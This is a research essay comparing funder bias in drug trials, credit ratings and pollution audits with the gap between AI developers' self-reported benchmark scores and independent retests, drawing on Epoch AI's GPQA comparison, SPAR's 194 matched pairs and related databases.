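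Outside the statin trials, there is good evidence that companies not only choose trials they expect to succeed but also publish the results selectively. *Randomised trials in context* (Pearce, Raman and Turner, 2015) describes a study by Melander and colleagues of 42 antidepressant trials that companies had submitted to the Swedish drug regulator. Half were positive and half were negative, so the companies had not predicted the results very well. Nineteen of the 21 positive trials were published as stand-alone papers, but only six of the 21 negative ones were. As a result, 76% of the trials in stand-alone papers were positive, compared with 50% of all the trials submitted.

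In the 2016 surgical study, Probst and colleagues found that papers on industry-funded trials more often claimed a success that their own data did not support (odds ratio 5.79, 2.13 to 15.68). Companies' choosing to test treatments they expect to work cannot explain such claims either.

### How a well-run trial can still mislead

Industry trials differ little from others on standard checks of how well a trial was run. Cochrane found no difference in whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, kept the assignments secret, followed up all the patients or reported outcomes selectively. Industry studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

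The checks concern how researchers carried out a trial. They mostly do not cover whether the trial's question was fair or whether other trials of the same drug remain unpublished.

A company can make its drug look good by comparing it with a placebo when an effective treatment already exists, or with too low a dose of a rival drug. Seidler, Hunter and colleagues (2019), in *Associations between industry involvement and study characteristics*, looked for such choices in 1,433 trials registered in Australia and New Zealand, often before any results were known. Of the trials with industry involvement, 40% used an active control, such as standard care or another dose, compared with 58% of the other trials.

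But those industry trials were also more likely to be at an early stage, and Seidler and colleagues did not adjust for this. Other studies have not found the same pattern. In the American register, industry trials were more likely than others to use an active comparator. In Naci and colleagues' statin trials, about 44% of industry trials and 43% of the rest used placebo controls. Weak comparators therefore probably matter in some areas of medicine and not in others.

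Researchers can also check whether the funding difference shrinks when they compare trials of the same type. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* covers drugs made from living cells or organisms. Overall, 85% of industry-funded trials and 67% of the others had a positive main result. The figures were 85% and 71% among trials with an active comparator, and 89% and 80% among those with a placebo or no comparator. The difference falls from 18 points to 14 and 9, and is no longer statistically significant in either group. The choice of comparator may explain part of the overall difference, but only 37 trials declared no industry funding, which is too few to establish how much.

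Researchers can also influence results by choosing what to measure. Pearce and colleagues cite a study that found at least 13 named scales for the severity of eczema, along with modified, newly invented and unpublished ones. Unpublished scales are especially risky because researchers can design them after seeing the data.

Researchers can search the data for a group of patients in whom the drug seemed to work. If a drug has no effect at all, testing it separately in 12 groups gives a 46% chance that at least one will show a significant difference. Pearce and colleagues describe a heart trial in which the treatment appeared to help patients born under Scorpio four times as much as others. Publishing the best of several benchmark runs creates the same problem.

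Companies can also publish the same success more than once. Pearce and colleagues describe a study of 84 published trials of ondansetron, an anti-nausea drug, that found 28% of the data on treated patients were duplicates. A reviewer who did not notice the duplicates would count those patients twice.

Sismondo argues that all this is easier because companies usually control the research as well as paying for it. By his account, 70–75% of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research firms, company statisticians often analyse the data, and ghostwriters draft papers published under academics' names. For example, he says the drug company Merck used most of the design choices available in its trials of the painkiller rofecoxib, including comparators, doses and trial length, to improve its published results.

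### Food and drink companies

Food companies also fund research on their own products. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses a study by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juices. Industry was the only funder of 24 publications, and 52 declared no industry support. The rest had mixed funding or did not disclose it. The odds of a favorable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the research.

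The sharpest difference was in interventional studies, in which researchers give people a drink and measure what happens. None of the 16 funded solely by industry reported an unfavorable outcome, compared with seven of the 19 others. If funding made no difference, the chance that all seven unfavorable studies would be among those 19 would be less than 1%.

That comparison does not show how the difference arose, because funders may study different questions. A soft-drink company might test whether a drink helps athletes recover, while a public health institute tests whether the same drink makes children gain weight. Both could report accurate results.

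Some evidence suggests that food companies steer research towards certain questions. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study by Fabbri and colleagues of projects sponsored by the food industry. About 40% concerned lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health, and 10% concerned highly processed foods. Research of this kind can shift attention away from a product even if no study contains a false result.

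Not every nutrition study has found an association. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibres meant to improve digestion. The overall conclusion was positive in 32 of 40 industry-funded trials (80%) and 7 of 11 trials with other funders (64%). The difference was not significant (risk ratio 1.26), but 11 trials are far too few to rule out an association as large as the one Cochrane found.

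### Conclusions are easier to bend than results

In most of these studies, funding is associated at least as strongly with conclusions as with results. In the Cochrane review, the risk ratios of 1.34 for conclusions and 1.27 for results are close enough that the difference could be chance. The review's finding that results and conclusions agreed less often in industry-sponsored studies is better evidence that the two associations differ.

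In an unusual case from animal research, industry-sponsored studies of statins measured smaller benefits than other studies but more often reached conclusions favoring the drugs. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined 49 animal studies of whether statins protect against clogged arteries. Eighteen of 19 industry-sponsored studies (94.7%) reached a conclusion that favored the statin, compared with 21 of 28 others (75.0%).

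Reviews of the evidence can differ in the same way. According to Pearce and colleagues, Jørgensen and colleagues compared industry-funded reviews with Cochrane reviews of the same drugs and found that all of the industry-funded reviews recommended the drug, while none of the Cochrane reviews did.

One would expect this if companies found it easier to influence a paper's wording than its measurements. A trial's data limit what researchers can report, but researchers can choose how much weight to give a small benefit in the conclusion.

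### Researchers without industry money have biases too

All these comparisons use studies by other researchers as the standard. Sismondo defends this by arguing that other funding sources should not consistently push results in one direction.

Academics without industry funding can also gain from positive findings. At the National Academies workshop, the cardiologist Adrian Hernandez gave the hypothetical example of a young researcher who invents a treatment and tests it with money from a university that may profit from it. The study would count as non-industry research, although both the researcher and the university would gain from a good result. The larger benefits in the animal studies without industry money may reflect pressures like these, or weaker methods.

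Some non-industry research is also less careful. In the hand surgery study, 28% of unfunded trials followed a standard reporting checklist, compared with 56% of industry-funded ones.

A risk ratio does not measure how far either group is from the truth. Suppose perfect research would favor a drug in 50% of trials. If independent researchers favor it in 60% and industry in 76%, the ratio is 1.27 and both groups exaggerate. If independent researchers dislike the drug and favor it in 45%, while industry favors it in 57%, the ratio is still 1.27, but industry is 7 percentage points too high instead of 26.

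AI test scores have the same problem. An independent score may come from a tester that gains attention by exposing failures, or from an academic group with a method to promote. The reporting gap is the difference between the developer's score and the independent one, so one has to examine both parties before blaming the developer.

### Which mechanisms carry over to AI testing

Several of these mechanisms have close counterparts in AI. Testing a drug against a low dose of its rival is like comparing one's own model at maximum effort with a competitor's at a lower setting. A new, unpublished eczema scale resembles a developer's internal benchmark. Reporting only the patients who benefited resembles choosing a subset of tasks after seeing the scores.

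In 189 of the 192 statin trials that Bero and colleagues reviewed, the main outcome was a stand-in such as cholesterol level, because heart attacks and deaths take much longer to study. An accurate cholesterol result can be a poor guide to how many heart attacks a drug prevents, just as an accurate benchmark score can be a poor guide to how useful a model is at work.

Unreported benchmark runs are the AI counterpart of unpublished drug trials, but they are harder to count. Melander and colleagues could identify the unpublished antidepressant trials because a regulator held the results of all 42. Nobody appears to keep a comparable record of developers' benchmark runs. A run is also far cheaper than a drug trial, so a developer can afford many more of them.

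Developers can also claim more in a launch announcement than their scores support, just as researchers can draw conclusions that go beyond their data. Comparisons of developers should therefore record claims and scores separately. The medical evidence suggests that differences between developers might be clearer in the claims than in the scores.

Ghostwriting is less relevant to AI evaluations because it relies on a paper appearing to come from independent academics, whereas developers openly publish launch tables as their own. The closest AI equivalent would be a developer secretly paying an outside tester. Covert duplication also matters little, since it mainly distorts reviews that pool patients from many trials, and a repeated benchmark score is easy to recognise.

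The innocent explanation applies only in part, because a model's quality cannot explain a gap between the developer's result and an outsider's result for the same model. In medicine, an equally clean comparison requires trials of the same drug with different funders. But a developer can still mislead by publishing only the benchmarks on which its model does best. The two statin trials raise a similar problem, since each company's drug won that company's own comparison.

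The medical studies also provide little evidence about business models. They compare people who have a stake in a product with people who do not, so they are relevant to whether developers' scores are inflated at all. None of them sorts drug companies by whether they depend on sales or on investors' money. Bero and colleagues came closest because they compared companies with one another, but they distinguished the companies by whose drug was being tested.

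Contamination has no real medical counterpart. A company can choose favorable patients for a trial, but a drug cannot be trained on the test questions as an AI model can. Medical research therefore provides no estimate of how large the new-question gap might be. An inflated AI score should be easier to detect than an inflated drug result, however, because an outsider can often rerun a public benchmark within days, while repeating a large drug trial takes years.

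## Studies in which the party paying the tester changed

A drug company chooses which of its drugs to test and what to compare them with. Comparing trials a company funded with trials it didn't therefore mixes the effect of the money with the effects of those choices. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) found that companies funding psychiatric drug trials tested more effective drugs and compared them with weaker competitors.

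Researchers can better isolate the effect of funding when the payer changes and the product stays the same. If a drug beats a rival when its own maker pays for the trial, but loses to the same rival when somebody else pays, the quality of the two drugs cannot explain the difference. The evidence is stronger if the same tester works for both payers, or if the payer is chosen at random.

However, a business-model effect among AI developers would resemble an effect of the type of firm, not an effect of who pays the tester. Only one of the four main studies discussed here compares types of firm, in this case large and small drug companies.

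### The same drugs under different sponsors

Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and later funded trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. In double-blind trials of the two drugs, Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of three with other funding.

Oostrom gathered comparisons like this from 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial, employed one of the authors, or appeared in the authors' declared conflicts of interest.

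Trials comparing the antidepressant paroxetine with a placebo illustrate the method. In sponsored trials, 47% of patients on paroxetine and 31% of those on the placebo responded to treatment, a difference of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%, a difference of two points. The estimated effect of sponsorship is 16 − 2 = 14 points.

Across all the drug pairs, sponsorship raised a drug's measured advantage by 0.17 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.07 to 0.27). The average advantage was 0.35, so sponsorship could account for about half of it. Sponsorship also raised a drug's chance of coming first in its trial by 28 percentage points, and the average chance was 39%.

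The estimate was 0.25 for drug pairs that only industry had tested, and 0.16 for pairs with at least one trial without industry funding. One would expect this difference, because two rival companies each have a reason to favor their own drug, while a university has no stake in either. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

Most of the effect seems to come from which trials were published. Among sponsored drugs, a result one standard deviation better was 15 percentage points more likely to be published. Among unsponsored drugs, the difference was three points, which could be due to chance. The trial characteristics Oostrom could observe, such as dose, length and patients' age, explained only about 4% of the effect, although the confidence interval extends to 45%.

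Oostrom also estimated how much the effect would shrink if every trial were public. Adding the 77 unpublished trials that had come to light reduced it by about 20%. But many more are probably missing, since the sample had results for only 23% of 163 similar trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If the sample, including those 77, contained only a quarter of all trials conducted, the effect would shrink by about 90%. This estimate assumes that the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones that surfaced, which nobody can check.

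The effect also fell from 0.22 standard deviations to about 0.07 after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require preregistration. Other disclosure rules and norms changed in the same period, so preregistration may not explain the whole drop.

These results seem to conflict with Naci and colleagues' finding that sponsorship had no clear effect on how far statins lowered cholesterol. One possible reason is that cholesterol is measured by a laboratory test, while psychiatrists score depression by judgment, which Oostrom notes leaves more leeway. Noisier scores also give a company a wider range of results to choose from when it decides what to publish, just as a developer gains more from reporting its best run when a benchmark is noisy.

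Sponsors were not randomly assigned to trials, and the sponsored trials took place about four years earlier on average. The estimate falls to 0.14 after adjusting for how long the drug had been on the market, and to 0.10 if larger trials are given more weight. The estimate for antipsychotics alone is not statistically significant. Kush Dhody, president of a contract research company, told Drug Discovery News that the findings may not extend to other kinds of drugs.

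### Large and small drug companies

*P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) looked for signs of manipulated or missing results in 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials in the American trial register. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the drug makes no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. The trials were either phase II, which tests a drug on relatively few patients, or phase III, which is larger and matters most to regulators.

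If researchers often made failed results look significant, there would be a cluster of results that were only just significant. Earlier studies had found such clusters in academic journals, but Adda and colleagues found none in the register.

In phase III trials by companies outside the ten largest, the number of results jumped at the 5% threshold for statistical significance and stayed high among more significant results, which suggests that some companies did not report failures. The jump for the ten largest companies could have been due to chance. Secondary outcomes, which matter less for a drug's approval, showed no meaningful jump.

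In industry trials, the share of significant results rose from 45.7% in phase II to 70.6% in phase III, while in non-industry trials it stayed at about 35%. Such a rise can be legitimate, since a company can save money by dropping a drug that did badly in phase II. To account for this, Adda and colleagues matched each phase II trial with any later phase III trial of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how much a good phase II result raised the chance of a phase III trial, and used that to estimate how many phase III results should have been significant.

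| | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of significant results | 21.9 points | 25.8 points |
| Part explained by dropping weak drugs | 18.5 points | 7.4 points |
| Unexplained part | 3.4 points | 18.4 points |

The 3.4 points could be due to chance, but the 18.4 points are statistically significant. About 34% of smaller companies' phase II results led to a phase III trial, compared with 25% for the largest companies. Because smaller companies were less selective, their share of significant results would be expected to rise less, but it rose more. The pattern held up when the researchers tried 56 definitions of a large company.

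Adda and colleagues suggest that a small company may have more to gain from a misleading result and less reputation to lose if somebody exposes it. They did not test this explanation, and they call their findings exploratory.

Their calculation also assumes that a drug would produce about the same test statistic in phase III as in a similar phase II trial. That is a strong assumption, because phase III trials usually have more patients. If a drug works, doubling the number of patients multiplies the expected test statistic by about 1.4, which can make a result significant when it would otherwise have fallen just short. Large companies also enlarge their trials between phases, so this would explain the difference only if small companies enlarged theirs more.

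### When Standard and Poor's began to charge issuers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the companies that issue bonds now usually pay for the ratings. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) describes critics' argument that this distorts the agencies' incentives when they have too little fear of losing their reputation or being penalized by regulators.

Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Moody's began to charge issuers in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this delay as a natural experiment, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. A change in the economy or in the quality of bonds should affect both agencies' ratings, so a change in S&P's ratings relative to Moody's suggests a cause specific to S&P.

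While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the two no longer differed. Jiang and colleagues estimated the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The rise lowered the interest rate issuers paid by about 0.1 percentage points, a saving of $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

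S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees, or had weaker credit and so more to gain from a better rating. A general relaxation of S&P's standards would not obviously produce this pattern.

But the comparison doesn't show which ratings were right, because Moody's had its own incentives and S&P may have been too harsh before 1974. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues for this reading. It found that issuer-paid agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, possibly because an agency with a contract may learn things from the issuer that the public doesn't know. Better information could have improved ratings on average while fees inflated some of them.

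Later studies also give little reason to treat investor-paid ratings as neutral. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations limit how many low-rated bonds some investors can hold, so an upgrade can help those clients buy the bonds they want. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports a similar bias towards clients' positions among study participants, though the bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors.

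### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. Under the usual system the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors presumably did not take all the readings.

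Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half of them, chosen at random, kept the usual system. The researchers made four changes for the rest:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
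- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the colleges' earned more.

The colleges also checked some plants under the usual system, so the researchers could measure something close to a reporting gap. The auditors of those plants reported that 7% exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the colleges' readings. That clustering just below the limit is hard to explain unless auditors invented many of the numbers.

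Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants also cut their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The result therefore cannot be due to the new system attracting firms that were more honest.

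Part of the 29% may not be false reporting. Plants knew their audit dates in advance, so some may have cleaned up for the day, whereas the colleges arrived unannounced. This should not account for the improvement, because plants had advance notice under both systems.

The larger problem is that the experiment tested the four changes as a package. It shows that the package worked, but not how much of the improvement came from the change of payer. Auditors reported higher pollution under the new system from the first season, before they were rewarded for accuracy, and their readings jumped again when the reward began. Random checks were in place throughout, so they could have produced much of the early effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other; for example, central payment would do little good if plants could still shop for a lenient auditor.

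### Which results concern the type of firm

The four studies vary different things. Only the comparison of drug companies by size changes the type of firm while keeping the payer's role the same.

| Study | What differed | What stayed the same | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oostrom | Who sponsored the trial | The pair of drugs | Payer |
| Adda and colleagues | The size of the company | Companies sponsored their own trials | Type of firm |
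| Jiang and colleagues | Whether investors or issuers paid S&P | The agency, with Moody's as a benchmark | Payer |
| Duflo and colleagues | Who chose and paid the auditor, and how closely others checked the work | The pollution limits and many of the audit firms | Payer and monitoring together |

The payer studies are evidence that AI developers' scores may be inflated in general, not that some developers inflate them more.

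Adda and colleagues' result is closer to the question, but it concerns company size rather than business model. A small drug company may be funded by investors or by steady sales of a few products, and the study did not separate these two groups. A difference between AI developers with different business models could likewise be due to size, or to the reputation that comes with it.

In two of the payer studies, the bias was larger where more money depended on the result, which gives some indirect support for a business-model effect. S&P's ratings rose only where the fee or the issuer's need for a good rating was greater. Oostrom found that sponsorship had a larger effect for drugs that doctors later prescribed more often, though the inflated results could also have caused the extra prescriptions. If the same holds in AI, a business model should matter to the extent that it changes what a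 higher score is worth. However, neither study compared firms with different sources of income.

### What carries over to AI testing

Oostrom's study is the closest match to a developer testing its own model, since in both cases the maker pays for evidence about its own product. But the psychiatrists in the drug trials did not know which patients had received the sponsor's drug, a safeguard that developers' tests usually lack.

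Oostrom's findings on publication also suggest that an outsider who reruns only the published benchmarks may miss much of the inflation, because it may come from developers leaving other results unreported.

Some drugs in Oostrom's data were tested both in trials funded by their makers and in trials funded by a competitor. AI researchers could make a similar comparison when a developer reruns a competitor's model for its own launch table, because the model then has one score from its maker and another from a rival. The difference between the two scores would overstate the maker's inflation if the rival had tested the model carelessly or in an unfavorable harness.

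The dispute over S&P's ratings also has a parallel in AI evaluation. A developer knows its model better than an outsider does, just as an issuer knows its own finances better, so a higher score from the developer may reflect better prompts and settings rather than inflation.

The rating and audit studies are more relevant to outside evaluators that developers pay. If a developer can choose its evaluator and replace it after a bad report, the evaluator has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor under Gujarat's usual system. Having investors pay would not necessarily solve this, since a developer's existing shareholders also benefit from a good report.

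An evaluator's ownership can matter as well as its fees. Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) found that Moody's gave more favorable ratings than S&P did to bonds from companies in which these two shareholders had important investments. An AI evaluator could face similar pressure if its owners also held a large stake in a developer, even if that developer never paid the evaluator.

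A tester can also be incompetent without a bad incentive. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) examined S&P's ratings of bonds backed by risky American home loans. Almost nobody issued such bonds after mid-2007, so S&P had almost no new fees to gain by keeping its old ratings high. In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS named 257 bonds that they expected to lose all their value. S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade, the range for relatively safe bonds. All 257 eventually lost all their value.

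Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill, but the forecasts come from Lucas's own work at the time, and S&P may also have been reluctant to admit earlier mistakes. The case is still a warning for AI evaluation, because a tester paid by a neutral fund can publish wrong scores too.

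## Developers' scores compared with independent retests

The average reporting gap across many matched pairs shows whether developers' scores tend to be higher than those from independent retests. Two projects have estimated this average, one at about one percentage point and the other at five.

### Seven models on one science benchmark

Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, with results from its own runs. For each of eight developers, it used the best-performing model it had tested. These models came out between 2023 and 2025, so the comparison includes no current models.

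The table omits one of the eight, Mistral Large, because its score wasn't self-reported. Mistral had published no GPQA score for the model, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Reporting gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
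| DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |

The gaps average 1.1 points, and six of the seven are positive. If positive and negative gaps were equally likely, at least six of the seven would be positive about 6% of the time. This is weak evidence that developers' scores tend to be slightly higher than retest scores.

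Epoch AI tested each gap separately with a z-test, which divides the gap by the standard error of Epoch AI's score. For Llama 4 Maverick, the result is 2.8 / 2.8 = 1. A result above 1.96 or below -1.96 would have counted as significant, and no model's result was close to either threshold. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

However, the test can detect only large gaps. A gap would have to reach 3.9 points for Grok 4, or 6.3 for Claude Opus 4.1, to count as significant. If a developer's score were five points too high, a test with a typical standard error of 2.7 points would fail to detect it slightly more than half the time. The results rule out very large gaps on this benchmark, but they don't show that the two sets of scores are equal.

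A question-by-question comparison would be a more sensitive test. Part of each standard error reflects which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and that part should cancel out because both testers used the same 198 questions. But the comparison would require the developers' individual answers.

Independent scores can also be influenced by the scores they are meant to check. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how evaluators who access a model through an outside hosting company experiment until they can reproduce known scores. This is a sensible way to find bugs, but testers who look for mistakes mainly when their score is below the developer's will agree with the developer too often.

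### 194 pairs from 15 benchmarks

Sam Donahue, a fellow at the AI safety and governance research programme SPAR, collected many more pairs of developer and independent scores. According to SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher than independent ones across 194 matched pairs (95% confidence interval 3.51 to 6.55).

The scores came from three collections. Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 results from its own tests. LLM Stats, a website that gathers developers' published scores, supplied 2,315. Epoch AI's database added 353, about half of them from developers.

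These collections often use different names for the same model, so Donahue had a language model match them. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the language model grouped company names first, then model names within each company, and then benchmark names. If the language model's confidence in a model match was below 0.85, the program repeated the query three times and accepted the match only if all three answers agreed.

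Donahue then graded each pair. A Gold pair has the same model, benchmark and test set-up. In a Silver pair, one of these is uncertain, and in a Bronze pair, the set-ups are known to differ. The gap between the scores in a Bronze pair may therefore come from the different set-ups, even if both scores are accurate.

The set-up is difficult to check because developers rarely publish the necessary details with their scores. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a database of public test results that includes 180 model-benchmark pairs scored by both the developer and an outsider. For these pairs, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of an answer, while the outsiders' entries contained 17% of them. When such details were missing, Donahue's method had the language model judge whether the set-ups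 matched.

Donahue lists several other limitations. A single language model, Gemini 3 Flash, verified the matches. An audit of the method found 27 problems. The serious ones included a bias towards the reasoning versions of models, rough conversions between scoring scales and arbitrary cut-offs for outliers.

The individual gaps also vary widely around the average. If the 194 pairs are independent, the confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the gaps are also roughly normally distributed, about a third of them would be negative. But the pairs are probably not independent, because many share a model or benchmark, so an interval that accounted for this would probably be wider than the published one.

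A small number of badly matched pairs could account for much of the average. If 174 pairs had an average gap of two points and the other 20, which compared different harnesses, had an average gap of 31, the overall average would be about five points. Donahue's example of a matched pair is Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash on GPQA Diamond, for which the developer reported 83.7% and Artificial Analysis reported 83.5%. The project's website describes this 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, but it is far below five points and much closer to what Epoch AI found on the same benchmark.

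Mismatches can also make a developer appear to understate its results. Reuel and colleagues note that LLM Stats lists GPT-5 at 84.7% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, while Artificial Analysis lists it at 98.9%. This 14-point gap more likely comes from different versions or settings of the model than from OpenAI understating its own result.

Donahue found no significant difference in reporting gaps between US and Chinese developers, but reports two p-values for this comparison. The headline figure is 0.29, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13 from a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks instead of averages. The two pages also count slightly different numbers of models and benchmarks, so the p-values may come from different versions of the data.

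The gaps vary so much that a moderate difference between the countries could easily go undetected. Even if the 194 pairs were split evenly between them, the average gaps would have to differ by about three points for the difference to be significant. Sorting developers by business model would create smaller groups, so the differences would have to be even larger. The project does chart the average gap for each developer, which such a comparison would require.

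### Why the two estimates differ

Chance alone probably does not explain the difference. Epoch AI's standard errors give a 95% interval of roughly −0.9 to 3.1 points for its average gap, entirely below Donahue's.

The choice of benchmarks is a more likely explanation. Epoch AI used only GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test on which the harness has little effect, while Donahue's average covers 15 benchmarks. Gaps can be much larger on tests in which the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. According to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), GPT-5.1 scored 68% on this coding benchmark in Epoch AI's harness, 8.3 points below the 76.3% that OpenAI reported.

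The gap between a developer's score and an independent retest depends on the tester's harness as well as the developer's. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. An upgrade like this can shrink the gap even if developers do nothing differently.

Developers and independent testers may not run the same tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but Epoch AI uses the 484 that work on its systems, and OpenAI used 477 when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could become anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how the model would have done on the other 23.

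The way a tester connects to the model can affect scores more than any of this. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks, between its own programming interface and the standard one that many testers use. An outside tester using the standard interface could therefore get a very different score from MiniMax's, even if MiniMax had reported its score accurately.

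Some retests deliberately use a different harness from the developer's. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety ran every model in the same harness, with a command line and no specialised tools. This is a fair way to compare models with one another, but an accurate score from a harness built for the developer's own model will still tend to be higher than the retest score.

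Whether to call that gap inflation depends on what customers get. The developer's score may be a better guide for customers if the harness is sold as a coding product, but the outsider's score is probably more useful if the developer uses the harness only internally.

The choice of models may also contribute. Epoch AI picked each large developer's best model, whose scores probably attract the most scrutiny. Donahue's collection tracks more than 400 models. Outsiders are more likely to test some of these through unreliable hosts, and that lowers the independent score.

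Epoch AI's estimate is cleaner than Donahue's, but it covers only one benchmark, which is unusually easy to rerun. Donahue's estimate is broader, but an unknown part of its five-point gap comes from differences in harness and from matching errors. A gap of one or two points is reasonable to expect on simple question-and-answer tests. The gap is often larger on agentic tests, but there is no good estimate of how much of it developers cause.

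### Larger collections of scores

More recent projects have gathered far more results, but they do not settle the matter. Reuel and colleagues' database had about 102,000 results in June 2026. In 181 cases, at least two organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, and in 94 of those cases (52%) the scores differed by more than 5%. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* describes the project's website, where the figure for a later and larger version of the database is 21%.

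Both percentages count differences in either direction, including those between two outside testers, so neither measures inflation. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro, for example, the database lists Llama 3.2 at 20.9% from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and 61.8% from the testing organisation Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models.

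Matching errors probably caused some of the other disagreements too. When Reuel and colleagues checked a sample of their automatic matches by hand, 98.3% of the model names were correct, but only 77.4% of the benchmark names were. Donahue's project has the same problem, because two tests with nearly identical names can contain different questions.

The most promising data are in *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), for which Lin and Lin collected 5,371 developer-reported scores on 148 benchmarks. They matched 824 scores from Artificial Analysis to a developer's score for the same model and benchmark, more than four times as many pairs as Donahue had. They used the pairs to study how to combine benchmarks into a ranking and did not examine whether developers' scores run high. The same data could provide a much better estimate of the reporting gap if someone first checked the test settings, since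 Lin and Lin found unresolved differences in settings on 38 of the benchmarks among the developers' scores alone.

### How few scores anyone retests

The 824 developer-reported scores that Artificial Analysis had retested make up only about 15% of those in Lin and Lin's collection. In Reuel and colleagues' database, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs have a score from only one party, although that party is often not the developer.

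Independent retests are also less common for agentic benchmarks, where they would be most useful because the harness affects scores most. The developer is the only source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

Developers seldom include third-party evaluations in their own reports, and the audit in *The novelty exposed* gives no sign that this is changing. It found such evaluations in four of the 14 reports from before 2024 and four of the 26 since. The audit also applied a lenient standard, counting the Mistral 7B report for mentioning an independent evaluation by human judges.

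The audit sampled 40 reports at random, within each period, from 64 linked in the documentation of a widely used software library. This excluded models with no linked paper, which are the least documented. Two language models coded the reports and a third settled their disagreements. A program confirmed that every supporting quotation existed, but no human has checked the coding. The first two models agreed about third-party evaluation in 93% of the reports, so the count of eight is probably close to correct. The count doesn't cover tests that outsiders ran after a report came out.

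Of the 40 reports, 22 copied rivals' scores from other reports, which can make a single measurement look like several. If a developer publishes a score that is five points too high and three rivals copy it, a reader will find the same number in four places, although only the developer ran the test.

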